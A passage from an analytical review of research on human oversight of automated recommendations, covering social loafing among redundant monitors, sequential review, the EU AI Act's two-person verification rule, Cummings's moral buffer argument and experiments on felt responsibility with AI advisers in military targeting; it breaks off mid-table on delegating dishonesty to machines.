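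If each partner had checked independently and as often as the people working alone, the pairs would have covered about 137 cases, or 25 more than a single person. They covered only about 13 more, so loafing removed roughly half of the possible benefit. Partners who each checked 59% of the cases independently would have covered about 83% between them. The pairs covered slightly more than that, so they lost cases because each person made less effort, not because both tended to skip the same ones.

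The remaining gain of 13 cases was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues conclude that redundancy did not improve reliability. That conclusion is too strong for such a small experiment, since pairs did check more cases on average. But most of their advantage came in the first two of the twelve blocks. After that, people working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, while people in pairs checked slightly less. The automation never failed, so the experiment measured how often people checked but not how many errors they would have caught.

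Checking less can be a sensible response to having a partner. Cymek and colleagues cite the psychologists Karau and Williams, who think that people make an effort on a shared task only as far as they expect it to affect the result. If the partner catches a proportion *q* of the errors, the earlier condition for a worthwhile check, that the expected loss (1 − *r*)*L* exceeds the cost *c*, becomes

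(1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)*L* > *c*.

When automated recommendations are right 94% of the time, checking one is worthwhile only if a missed error would be at least about 17 times as bad as the effort of checking. If a partner catches half of the errors, that threshold rises to about 33 times. But the partner can reason in the same way, and then neither is as careful as the other assumes.

People may not notice when they put in less effort. Participants in pairs agreed much less strongly that they were solely responsible for the monitoring, but they did not report feeling significantly less motivated or less liable for it. A supervisor who asked whether they took the task seriously would have learned little about how often they checked.

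### What happens when each person's work is visible?

Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, divided 46 participants into three groups. One group worked alone, one worked with a partner, and one worked with a partner but also expected to have their own monitoring tracked and to hear the results. Those who had a partner but expected no individual feedback checked less than the other groups and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure of the automation. Expecting feedback reduced the effect. Domeinski and others (2007) also found that people checked less when they had a partner.

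In both of these studies, people working alone already checked about as often as they could, so the researchers could not properly compare pairs with individuals. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) made that comparison in two experiments. People in pairs who did not expect individual feedback each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and a pair's combined performance was no better than one person's. When people in pairs expected individual feedback, each did about as well as someone working alone, and the pair together did better.

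If people each do a quarter worse when they work with a partner, that can cancel the benefit of the partner when individuals are already good. If a person alone finds 89% of failures, two loafing partners find about 67% each and 89% together. But if a person alone finds only half of the failures, two partners who each do a quarter worse should still find about 61% between them. Skitka's students did so badly alone that each partner's error rate would have had to rise from 54% to about 73% to wipe out the benefit, assuming that partners checked independently and either could veto. Loafing is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason why her pairs gained so little.

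Expecting individual feedback is a mild form of imposed accountability, and it worked in these experiments. The participants had little reason to care about a fictional chemical plant, so the prospect of feedback may have mattered more to them than the accountability instruction did to the airline pilots.

### Does it help to check after someone else?

Partners in these experiments worked in parallel, but in most organisations reviewers work in sequence, and the second knows that the first has approved. *Lean back or lean in?*, an article on working with robots, describes a 2022 study by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second checkers found that the first made almost no errors, they checked less often over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone.

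*Lean back or lean in?* (2023) reports an experiment in which 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot appeared to have already inspected, with its findings marked in red. The robot marked every defect until the last quarter of the session, when it missed five. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, while students working alone found 4.2.

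The students working after the robot uncovered as much of each image as the others and spent as long on it. They also said they had tried hard and felt responsible. The researchers suspect that these students were looking but not seeing, like some of the students who used AutoCAMS. The evidence is moderate, because the reported *p*-value (0.029) appears to come from a one-sided test and would be about twice as large in a two-sided one.

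The second check still helped. In the last quarter, the robot and student together found about 22 of the 24 defects, whereas a student alone would find about 19. A reviewer who follows a reliable first checker catches some of the leftover errors, but fewer than the organisation may expect.

Second reviewers might also defer to a first reviewer because of who that person is. *Minimizing social bias with sequential collaboration* found little sign of this. Participants could revise a judgement made by an earlier participant, and information about that person's expertise, gender or group had no significant effect in four of the five experiments. The largest experiment, with 878 people, found an effect of expertise, but the researchers considered it too small to be important. In the 2022 study, by contrast, second checkers saw for themselves how reliable the first was, so a strong record may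 cause more deference than a description of someone's expertise. These findings are weaker evidence about a military hierarchy, where a junior officer who overrules a senior one may suffer for it.

### Several approvals of one target

Suppose software nominates a building as a target, and an analyst, a targeting officer, a lawyer and a commander approve it in turn. This is nominally four checks, but all four people see the software's output and the video it used, and the last three also see the earlier approvals.

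If the video shows the wrong building, this common-cause error can mislead all four. Let *s* be the proportion of wrong nominations for which all the available evidence is misleading in this way. If *n* reviewers otherwise check independently, the proportion of wrong nominations that gets through is

*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*ⁿ.

Adding reviewers cannot bring this below *s*. In the table, *p* is the students' 54% and *s* is 20%, a value assumed for illustration. In the last column, later reviewers also defer and accept 80% of the detectable errors that reach them.

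| Reviewers | Independent checks | With common-cause errors | With common-cause errors and deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 29% | 43% | 55% |
| 3 | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| 4 | 9% | 27% | 42% |

Four reviewers in the last column let through almost five times as many errors as four independent ones. They still do better than a single reviewer, but only because the calculation assumes that the first reviewer stays as careful as before. If the analyst relaxes because three people will check the target later, part of that benefit disappears too. Cymek and colleagues describe an example from the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Teams of two or three are then more reliable than one person, but larger teams eventually become less reliable.

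A list of approvals can also make the last reviewer too confident. Suppose that 90% of nominations are correct, and that a reviewer approves 95% of correct ones and 54% of wrong ones. After three independent approvals, the chance that the target is wrong is about 2%. If the second and third reviewers copied the first, the chance is about 6%. A commander who counts the signatures as separate judgements would underestimate the risk by a factor of three.

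It can be hard to tell afterwards why several reviewers agreed. In 2004, FBI fingerprint examiners wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, and an independent expert later agreed with them at a closed hearing. The FBI withdrew the match after Spanish police attributed the print to another man. The two men's prints may have been similar enough to mislead anyone, or the later examiners may have relied on the earlier conclusion, and their agreement alone doesn't show which.

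Two people can have an advantage over one when the enemy is hard to recognise. *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration* (Bakx, 2010), a thesis on Apache attack helicopters, suggests that their two-pilot crews benefit from what Bakx calls social redundancy. The advantage should be greater if the pilots look at different things than if both study the same image.

### What could make a second check independent?

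Under a blind second judgement, the second reviewer examines the evidence and records a conclusion before seeing the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. This keeps the second reviewer from being swayed by a recommendation that might also have swayed the first, and leaves no earlier approval to defer to. The evidence for this method is indirect. The 2022 study suggests that second checkers relax after watching a first checker succeed, which they can't do if the first checker's work is hidden. But the chemical-plant partners couldn't see each other's work either, and they still checked less than people working alone, so hiding the first decision doesn't prevent loafing.

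Individual feedback addresses loafing more directly and has the best experimental support. An organisation could record each reviewer's judgement separately, compare it with what turned out to be true, and tell the reviewer the result. Telling reviewers only how often the whole chain was right would recreate the conditions under which the Berlin participants loafed.

Neither arrangement helps when every reviewer has the same misleading video. To catch the error, the second reviewer needs a separate source, such as recent images from another aircraft that the software has not processed. Engineers install backup components on the same principle. As Cymek and colleagues explain, two independent parts that each fail one time in ten will both fail only one time in a hundred. But the sources must not share an earlier input. If an old map determined where both aircraft pointed their cameras, two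 clear videos can show the same wrong building.

These arrangements take more time because the second reviewer has to do the whole job instead of approving someone else's work. Adding people also conflicts with Cummings's moral argument for involving few of them. Two reviewers who work separately and use different evidence would be easier to reconcile with her advice than a chain of five who share a screen.

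### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a second check on remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

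Under *Recital 73*, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, it may be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications separately, although the word "separately" alone could mean that each person must reach a judgement without knowing the other's. Both people can work for the same organisation, and one of them can be the person operating the system. Neither passage requires the second person to work blind or to use different evidence.

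An operator could accept a false match, and a colleague who sees the operator's confirmation could look at the same two photographs and confirm it too. They are especially likely to make the same error because a false match usually involves two people who look alike, and the resemblance that caused the software's error may also mislead both reviewers. Comparing the photographs with a travel record or an identity document would be a better second check than comparing them with each other again.

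Other parts of the Act are more promising. Article 12.3(d), as reproduced by myctrl.tools, requires the logs to identify the people who verified each result. That makes individual feedback possible, although an organisation could keep the names and never use them. Article 14 requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them stay aware of automation bias. This requirement resembles the training that reduced commission errors among Skitka's students but had no detectable effect on airline crews.

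There is no practical experience with the rule yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*).

The rule will not cover software that armed forces use to select targets, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*). Armed forces could adopt a similar rule, but if they copied the wording of Article 14(5), a second officer could comply by watching the same video as the first and adding another approval.

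## What is the argument that interfaces create a moral buffer?

Mary Cummings flew F/A-18 fighters for the US Navy before she became an engineer who designs controls for unmanned vehicles. Cummings's 2004 article dealt with weapons that fly themselves and need a person only to change their goal, and with swarms of weapons that leave people even less to do. She worried that someone who changes the goal with a click may not feel that they have decided to kill anyone. The 2006 article gives the fuller argument. She does not number her premises there, but there are four of them:

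1. Remote computer interfaces put physical and emotional distance between their users and the people those users harm.
2. People treat computers as agents with a will of their own, and sometimes as legitimate authorities.
3. Because of this distance and the computer's apparent agency, users shift responsibility from themselves to the machine.
4. People who feel less responsible deliberate less before approving something harmful.

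Cummings concludes that a weapons interface can lead people to kill without properly considering the consequences, even if it leaves the final decision to them. She calls this a possibility, which is easy to establish, but a designer who has to give up speed or convenience to prevent the effect needs to know how large it is.

### Buffers and moral disengagement

Bandura (2002), in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, argues that people refrain from cruelty largely because they expect to condemn themselves for it. Moral disengagement turns off this self-censure for particular acts without changing the person's standards, so a man who would never hit a neighbour can bomb a city without feeling guilty.

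Cummings calls moral buffers possible "conduits" for disengagement, because they make it less clear who did what and the user can exploit that ambiguity. One officer could therefore disengage while another using the same screen does not. To show that the screen is a conduit, researchers would have to find more disengagement among people who use it than among similar people who don't.

Bandura describes several ways to disengage, and at least four of them fit the features that worry Cummings.

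| Feature of the equipment or procedure | Form of disengagement it could encourage |
|---|---|
| A screen far from the target | Ignoring or minimising the harm |
| An automated recommendation | Displacing responsibility onto an authority |
| Several people approving together | Diffusing responsibility across a group |
| Cheerful graphics or sanitised wording | Euphemism |

Each of these needs a different remedy. Showing an officer the people in a building may stop her from ignoring the harm, but she could still tell herself that the software chose the target.

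Bandura also cites a 1970 experiment by Tilker as evidence that even a strong sense of responsibility restrains people only weakly when they can't see the harm they do. If so, distance can make people more willing to cause harm without making them feel less responsible. An officer might then accept full responsibility for a strike and still approve it too readily. Distance would still be dangerous, as Cummings argues, but through a different mechanism than the one Cummings proposes, and reminding officers of their responsibility would do little to reduce the danger.

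### Missiles, life support and a cheerful dog

Cummings's main military example is a missile that a commander can redirect within minutes of spotting a new target. With older missiles, planners spent months preparing a strike and could not change the target after launch. She fears that commanders who see the computer as the moral agent will be tempted to redirect missiles without deliberating as carefully.

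However, a commander with five minutes will deliberate less than one with five months, no matter how responsible each feels. Cummings (2010), a commentary on drones, reports that finding and identifying a suspected enemy and authorising an attack used to take days or weeks, but takes minutes or perhaps hours with drones. Evidence for a moral buffer would have to come from comparing commanders with equal time but different interfaces.

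Cummings's medical example is APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), a scoring system that hospitals use to judge when further treatment would be futile. She imagines a doctor saying that the computer, not the doctor, decided to turn off life support. APACHE's designers recommend it only for consultation, but Cummings thinks overworked staff who have seen it make accurate recommendations may come to follow it by default.

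APACHE predicts outcomes better for groups than for individuals. If 95% of patients with a certain score die despite treatment, five in every 100 would survive, but the score can't identify which five. A doctor who withdraws treatment from everyone with that score will lose all five, whereas one who also examines each patient might recognise some of them.

This example is useful because the doctor may be standing at the bedside, where any buffer would have to come from the recommendation rather than physical distance. But Cummings doesn't cite any doctor who talked or acted the way she describes, so APACHE is only an illustration of how a buffer might work.

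The third example is a Microsoft Excel-based tool for planning missile strikes that uses a happy cartoon dog to represent its help feature. Cummings argues that such a graphic could make planners feel more detached from the deaths they are planning. The tool's designers may simply have left the dog in, since Excel came with cartoon assistants at the time, but her argument still holds because a designer can create a moral buffer without meaning to.

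She offers no evidence that the cartoon dog changed anyone's decisions. The best support for her argument is a 1975 experiment, cited by Bandura, in which people behaved more cruelly when their aggressive acts had a sanitised label. That suggests the wording on an approval button may matter more than the cartoon. Bandura's examples of euphemisms include the military phrase "servicing the target", which means bombing it.

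### Does distance make it easier to kill?

Cummings relies partly on Dave Grossman, a military historian and psychologist who argues that people's resistance to killing falls as their distance from the victim grows. He reports many refusals in hand-to-hand combat and virtually none among people firing from far away.

Venable (2023), in *Living with Killing*, disputes part of this argument using the experiences of American bomber crews in the Second World War. Some bombardiers could not bring themselves to drop their bombs, even from several miles up. One blacked out over the target on his second mission, and the navigator had to release the bombs. After his bombs failed to drop on his first two missions, another bombardier, Charles Stevens, wondered whether he had made mistakes to avoid killing.

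Some of these men may have been afraid of dying rather than reluctant to kill. A medical officer who described such episodes as common also mentioned panics and attempts to bail out. Venable does give clear cases of guilt, including a bombardier who felt it after walking around a bombed city. But later guilt is compatible with Grossman's claim that distance makes the act easier, since a moral buffer could work during the bombing without preventing guilt afterwards.

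Grossman's evidence about close combat is also doubtful. He accepts the military writer S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only about one in five American infantrymen fired their weapons in that war, but Venable notes that many scholars have heavily criticised Marshall's methods. If more infantrymen fired, their resistance to killing at close range was weaker than Grossman thinks, and distance made less difference.

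Cummings's experimental evidence comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram's studies in the early 1960s. An experimenter ordered participants to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The learner was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. Cummings writes that 70% of participants refused to give the shocks when the learner was in sight, compared with 35% when he was remote and "completely out of contact".

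Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, give the counts from Milgram's original records.

| Position of the learner | Continued to the maximum 450 volts | Refused at some point |
|---|---|---|
| Next room, no cries | 26 of 40 | 35% |
| Next room, cries audible | 25 of 40 | 37.5% |
| Same room | 16 of 40 | 60% |
| Same room, with the participant holding his hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 70% |

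Cummings's 70% refusal rate comes from participants who had to touch the learner. Among those who were only in the same room as him, 60% refused. The difference in refusal rates between the same room and the next room is therefore 25 percentage points, rather than the 35 she reports, though chance is still an unlikely explanation for a difference that large.

Even the remote learner had some contact with participants. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) reports that the learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and again at 315. All 40 participants went to at least 300 volts, so even those who refused to continue had given 20 or more shocks. Nine of the 14 who refused stopped right after he pounded at one of these levels. This supports Cummings's view that signs of suffering matter, although the learner also stopped answering at 300 volts, which may have worried participants for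 a different reason.

These participants do not seem to have been emotionally distant. Many sweated, trembled or stuttered, and participants rated the pain of the last shocks at 13.4 out of 14 on average, yet most continued. Milgram's results support the claim that people harm others more readily from another room, but they don't show that people do so because they feel detached.

Milgram also ran these conditions as separate experiments at different times, so something other than distance could have caused part of the difference. To address this problem, Doliński and Grzyb varied the distances within one experiment with 160 people. According to Medical Xpress (2024), they found that people obey more when the authority is physically close. For someone who approves strikes, the distance to the commander may therefore matter as well as the distance to the target.

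### Do people treat computers as authorities?

Grossman and Milgram studied distance and did not test automated advice. Cummings cites research by Sarter and Woods to support the claim that people treat computers as agents. That research examined cockpit automation that acts without human intervention and gives pilots little feedback. Pilots ask questions about this automation such as "What is it doing?" and "Why did it do that?"

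When a car won't start, people ask such questions about it without believing that it has intentions. Even if the pilots did see the automation as an agent, they were questioning its behaviour, which is nearly the opposite of deferring to it. An approver may likewise think of the software as an unreliable colleague. Decision aids also differ from the systems in this research because a person must act before their recommendations take effect.

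Cummings's other evidence is a study in which Friedman and Millett interviewed 29 male computer science students. The students held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. But people can blame a computer without blaming themselves any less. An officer might think, perhaps correctly, that faulty software contributed to a wrongful strike, and also think that she should have caught the mistake.

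Some of Milgram's less familiar experiments, which Cummings doesn't use, are more informative about authority. When participants could choose the voltage themselves, only 1 of 40 went to the maximum, compared with 25 of 40 when an experimenter in the room gave the orders. When the experimenter left and a recording gave the instructions, 15 of 40 did. Orders mattered, but they had less effect when recorded than when given in person. A recommendation on a screen may have even less effect because it isn't an order, though people may credit a computer with knowledge they wouldn't expect of a tape recorder.

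In another of Milgram's experiments, the participant read out the questions while someone else gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 continued to the end. This is closer to Cummings's argument, because people went along with harm more readily when they were separated from the victim. But they were separated by another person, not an interface, and they only assisted. An officer who approves a strike makes the decision that sets the weapon in motion, and that decision may be harder to disown.

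### Does feeling less responsible make people less careful?

Cummings cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) for the link between accountability and careful decisions. In it, people who had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors. The experiment does not show that interfaces make people feel less accountable, because all the participants used the same simulation and decision aid. A test of that claim would need to vary the interface and measure how accountable people felt.

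Her summary of the experiment also leaves out that people who had to answer for speed or tracking cross-checked less. She repeats the mistaken claim that nearly all the students in the earlier experiment "almost always" followed incorrect recommendations.

Responsibility may also affect an approver's checks for accuracy and her judgment of harm differently. Bandura distinguishes a sense of duty to one's superiors from accountability for the effects of one's actions. He argues that the most effective functionaries in inhumane systems have a strong sense of duty but feel no responsibility for the harm. Such an officer might check every coordinate out of pride in accurate work and never think about the people there. She would rarely approve a strike on the wrong building, but she might readily approve one that hit the right building and killed too many civilians.

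Commission errors and moral disengagement can therefore occur separately. Cummings's argument may apply better to deciding whether an attack is justified than to checking whether the software has identified the target correctly.

### Distance and advice are different things

Cummings applies the term "moral buffer" both to a bombardier in 1943, who was far from his victims but had no software recommending targets, and to a doctor using APACHE, who has a recommendation but may be next to the patient. In 2010 she used the term for people's greater readiness to use deadly force at a distance, without mentioning recommendations.

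She could reply that distance and automated recommendations usually occur together in modern weapons, and that each may strengthen the other's effect. An officer who can't see the target has more reason to rely on the software's description of it. That is plausible, but evidence about the effect of one doesn't establish the effect of the other. If distance is the problem, removing the recommendation won't fix it, and the officer will lose whatever help the software gave her.

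An experiment could separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of not seeing the person affected by the decision. Some participants would receive a recommendation and others would not, and half of each group would see the person affected. If the recommendation made participants less careful only when they could not see that person, Cummings would be right to treat the two effects together.

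### Can video bring the victim closer?

Following Grossman, Cummings lists video screens among the devices that create emotional distance. A screen puts more distance between an officer and her target than standing in front of him would. But an officer watching detailed video may see far more of the people she could kill than a bombardier several miles up or a planner working from a list of coordinates would.

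In the 2010 commentary, Cummings allows that technology could make engagements safer and more ethical, because lawyers, politicians and military leaders can all watch the same video and agree on the right decision.

In Milgram's experiments, hearing the learner's cries through the wall increased refusals by only one person in 40, while putting him in the same room as the participant clearly increased them. Perhaps more information about a victim restrains people less than the victim's physical presence, which video can't provide. With only 40 people in each group, though, the cries could have raised refusals by 20 percentage points or more without the experiment reliably detecting it.

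The objection that good video makes victims feel closer is stronger for drones than for the strike-planning tool, because the planner never sees any video.

### Can detachment improve judgement?

Cummings accepts that police officers, medical staff and soldiers often need emotional distance to do their jobs. She distinguishes distance that protects the person or the team from technology that makes killing more palatable, though in practice the same screen can have both effects.

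Her later work gives a reason to value some of this distance. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she writes that stress, time pressure and fear of physical harm can strongly affect pilots' performance, and that drones help by removing the operator from danger. Operators still have decision biases and too much information to absorb in a short time.

The bomber crews show how strong emotion can interfere with a job. Venable describes a bombardier who became agitated as he watched his misaimed bombs hit farmhouses, and who afterwards avoided firing at the German fighters attacking his aircraft. Danger could also create pressure to bomb. Stevens was horrified at killing civilians, but even more frightened that his crew might die on a mission where he had dropped nothing. An officer working far from the battlefield does not have that reason to attack, although she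 may feel she owes an attack to troops on the ground.

Remote control is likely to encourage operators to be both calm about their own safety and indifferent to the people on the screen. These are different effects, and Cummings's argument depends only on the indifference. To encourage only calm, a designer would have to keep the operator safe while making the possible victims hard to ignore, and the evidence Cummings cites does not show whether an interface can do that.

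### Her advice to designers

Cummings recommends less automation where conditions change quickly, because no algorithm can account for every situation. This gives people more work, but she thinks it keeps them engaged in the decision and that effectiveness should come before efficiency. She also warns designers against making weapons controls look like a video game, especially when users must decide very quickly.

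She thinks accountability will mostly come from an organisation's structure and policies. The only concrete design measure she proposes for preserving it is to involve as few people as possible in a decision. She bases this on research into social loafing, and suggests that the computer may become a member of the group, so that people offload responsibility onto it as well as onto each other. If so, an officer who approves strikes alone is still sharing the task with the computer.

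Bandura supports the concern about groups, citing experiments in which people acted more cruelly under group responsibility than when they held themselves personally accountable. But involving fewer people also removes reviewers who might catch a mistake, and the studies of shared monitoring suggest that a second person can still help even when both make less effort.

Cummings's advice is also hard to reconcile with her later hopes for having lawyers, politicians and commanders watch the same video together. Such a group could catch an illegal strike that a lone officer would approve, but each member could also feel that the others had made the decision. Recording each member's judgement before the group discusses the strike would make it harder for anyone to shift responsibility to the others.

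### From feeling responsible to being able to judge

By 2019, Cummings had shifted her focus from the moment of approval to earlier decisions. She doubted that a person who releases a weapon from 4,000 miles away exercises meaningful control, and argued that the most meaningful human decisions are choosing targets and setting the conditions for attacking them. She wanted strict certification of autonomous weapons, including proof that they perform better than people in similar circumstances. She also wanted to end US weapons manufacturers' legal protection against liability for battlefield accidents.

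This would place more responsibility on engineers and senior officials, who have more time to think than someone approving a strike in seconds. But it would not solve the original problem, because the officials who choose targets also use computers and are even further from the consequences.

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz argues that AI targeting systems reduce operators' capacity to act as moral agents by shaping what they perceive, what they can know and how long they have to think. She rejects the view that weapons technology is a neutral tool. One of her examples is ATLAS, a US Army programme that aims to let ground vehicles acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than manual methods. The operator chooses from a list of "objects of interest" that the system has selected.

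In Cummings's account, the person approving a strike could judge it properly but feels less need to. In Schwarz's account, she may feel fully responsible and still be unable to judge it, because the system has selected what she sees and left her no time to look further. Making her feel more accountable would help only with the problem Cummings describes.

Schwarz's argument, like Cummings's, is mainly conceptual. *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article from Marine Corps University, notes that there has been little research on how autonomous weapons affect their users morally and psychologically.

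## Do people feel less responsible when a machine makes the recommendation?

The moral buffer argument assumes that people feel less responsible when a machine advises them. The oldest relevant evidence comes from Skitka's flight simulation, where students who made more errors tended to agree more strongly that the aid had let them offload responsibility. The correlation was 0.66 for commission errors, but with only 39 students, this result is compatible with a true correlation between about 0.43 and 0.81.

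Skitka asked students about responsibility after the flights, so a student who had ignored the gauges because she was absorbed in the joystick task may not have realised she had left them to the aid until she read the question. "Responsibility for gauge events" could also mean the job of watching the gauges, in which case agreeing would be weak evidence of how morally responsible a student felt.

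Trust in the aid could explain both the answers about responsibility and the errors, since people who believed the aid improved their accuracy also tended to make more commission errors (a correlation of 0.59). Skitka does not report how strongly that belief correlated with off-loading responsibility. If the correlation was 0.7, controlling for the belief would reduce the 0.66 correlation between off-loading responsibility and commission errors to about 0.43, which is still substantial.

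Her table also shows that the more often students thought the aid gave wrong directives, the fewer commission errors they made (−0.44). The accompanying text says the opposite, that those who considered the aid most reliable erred least. This seems to be a misreading of the table, because a high estimate of the aid's failures means low perceived reliability. Students who checked more would also have caught more of the aid's mistakes, so checking could explain both their higher estimates and their fewer errors.

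### Do people blame the computer?

*It's the Computer's Fault* (Friedman and Millett, 1995) is an early report of the interviews with 29 students that Cummings cites. It describes two scenarios. In one, a computer error gives a cancer patient too much radiation. In the other, a computer wrongly rejects a qualified job applicant.

Most of the students (83%) thought that computers could make decisions or have intentions, but only 21%, about six people, consistently blamed the computer for the error. Nearly all the reasons given for blaming the computer (96%) were that it had taken part in the events that led to the harm. When students blamed people, 80% of their reasons were that someone had fallen short of a reasonable standard, for instance through negligence. Students who blamed the computer therefore seem to have meant mostly that it helped cause the harm, which is compatible with holding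 a person morally responsible.

The researchers also varied who was overseeing the computer: nobody, someone with little authority such as a hospital orderly, or an expert such as the attending physician. This did not significantly affect whether students blamed the computer, although a study of 29 people could easily miss a difference. More importantly for Cummings's argument, the students were judging other people's accidents, and none of them had followed a computer's advice and then said how responsible they felt.

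### Cadets deciding whether to fire

In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) at Belgium's Royal Military Academy and two universities asked this question directly. They had 31 cadets play drone operators looking at a radar grid. An enemy left alone would kill five allies. Attacking would destroy it but could also kill 10, 20 or 30 allies nearby, with a probability of 10% to 50% depending on their distance.

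Each cadet worked with three levels of help. At the lowest, the display only marked the danger zone around the enemy. At the next, a coloured scale also showed the risk to allies. At the highest, the system instead recommended attacking or holding fire. After each block of trials, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely).

| Help from the system | Average felt responsibility | Choices with the lowest expected losses |
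|---|---|---|
| Danger zone only | 84 | 94.1% |
| Risk scale | 72 | 92.6% |
| Recommendation | 59 | 95.8% |

People felt significantly less responsible with either a risk scale or a recommendation than with no help. They felt less responsible with the recommendation than with the risk scale, but this difference fell just short of significance. The risk scale result suggests that information alone can make people feel less responsible, so replacing recommendations with status displays might not solve the problem.

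Decisions were not visibly worse despite the 25-point drop. Cadets chose the option with the lowest expected losses about as often with a recommendation as without one, and they did not decide faster overall. But the recommendation always favoured the option with lower expected losses, except in one case where the two were equal, so a cadet who followed it blindly would also have scored well, and the experiment could not produce the commission errors that matter here.

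The lower ratings may also be accurate. Someone who takes good advice has in a sense shared the decision, and can say so without caring less about the result. Even with a recommendation, the cadets' average rating was well above the middle of the scale. Some cadets may also have guessed what the researchers expected, because they all answered the same question with and without help.

A follow-up from the same group, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), gave cadets either an aggressive AI adviser or a conservative one. Both influenced their decisions in morally difficult cases, and cadets felt less responsible with either adviser than without AI. That the conservative adviser also had this effect suggests that people don't disclaim responsibility only to excuse killing.

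The drop was much smaller in another experiment from the group, with 36 cadets and officers. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports average felt responsibility of 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it, on the same 200-point scale. Participants rated each decision separately, after seeing its outcome. Those in the 2023 pilot rated a whole block of decisions at once, which may have drawn more attention to the system's role. Having 4 seconds to decide instead of 15 also reduced felt responsibility, from 73.3 to 70.8.

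### Measuring control without asking about it

People may say they feel responsible because they think they should. Some researchers therefore also measure the sense of agency, the feeling of causing something by one's own actions, with a task that does not mention responsibility. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the delay. People tend to judge the delay as shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily than when the movement was involuntary. Researchers call this temporal or intentional binding, and treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

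*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used time estimates to measure participants' sense of agency in an aircraft supervision task with different autopilot settings. The sense of agency weakened as automation increased, and the time estimates were related to participants' own reports of control.

The Belgian pilot study did not reproduce this result. The cadets' time estimates did not differ significantly between the three levels of help, although the responsibility they reported fell sharply. One possible reason is that the cadets chose and pressed the key themselves at every level, whereas an autopilot takes over part of the flying. Someone who approves a recommendation is in the cadets' position, because she still takes the final action herself.

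The measure is also disputed. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* cites research suggesting that temporal binding depends on seeing one event as the cause of another, whether or not anyone intended it. The Belgian results also conflict. In the pilot, time estimates indicated a weaker sense of agency in morally difficult cases than in easy ones, but in the 2025 follow-up with aggressive and conservative AIs, they indicated a stronger one. Until researchers can explain that reversal, time estimates are poor evidence that people feel either more or less morally responsible.

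### Less responsible than whom?

The Belgian experiments compare people who have a machine's help with people who decide without it, but a human adviser might have the same effect. According to *On the cognitive mechanisms supporting prosocial disobedience in a post-genocidal context*, earlier experiments found that people who obey orders have a weaker sense of agency and feel less responsible than people who choose freely. To show that machines have a special effect, researchers would have to compare them with human advisers or colleagues.

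Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, made such a comparison in four studies with 1,801 people, and the result goes against Cummings. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, with no indication of which member was at fault. They then rated the responsibility of a human member, who in some versions was the participant. The other member was either an AI or another human.

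| Whose responsibility participants rated | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Their own (first study) | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Their own (third study) | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Their own (fourth study) | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| Another person's (fourth study) | 64.1 | 55.1 |

People rated their own responsibility higher, on a 100-point scale, when their teammate was an AI than when it was a human. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to people seeing an AI as less autonomous than a human, and therefore less able to share the blame. But in the fourth study, participants still gave themselves 8 to 10 points less responsibility than they gave another person in the same position.

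These results and the Belgian ones can both be true. Suppose an officer would rate her responsibility at 90 if she decided alone, 80 with advice from software and 70 with advice from a colleague. Software would make her feel less responsible if she had been deciding alone, but more responsible if it replaced a colleague. In that case, a chain of human approvals would be a stronger moral buffer than software.

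The bank studies are only a partial test. The researchers did not preregister them, participants only imagined the mistake, and nobody had to accept or reject a recommendation. A person who reads about an ambiguous failure may also react differently from one who has just followed specific advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 cadets received advice on a moral dilemma from either a robot or a human. About half moved towards the recommended option in each group, but only 21 cadets had the human adviser, so the study would probably have missed a difference of 20 percentage points.

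### Telling a machine to cheat

A change in behaviour would be stronger evidence than a rating. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked people to report ten private die rolls and paid one US cent for each point they reported. An honest participant would earn about 35 cents, and one who always reported a six would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it.

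| How participants reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
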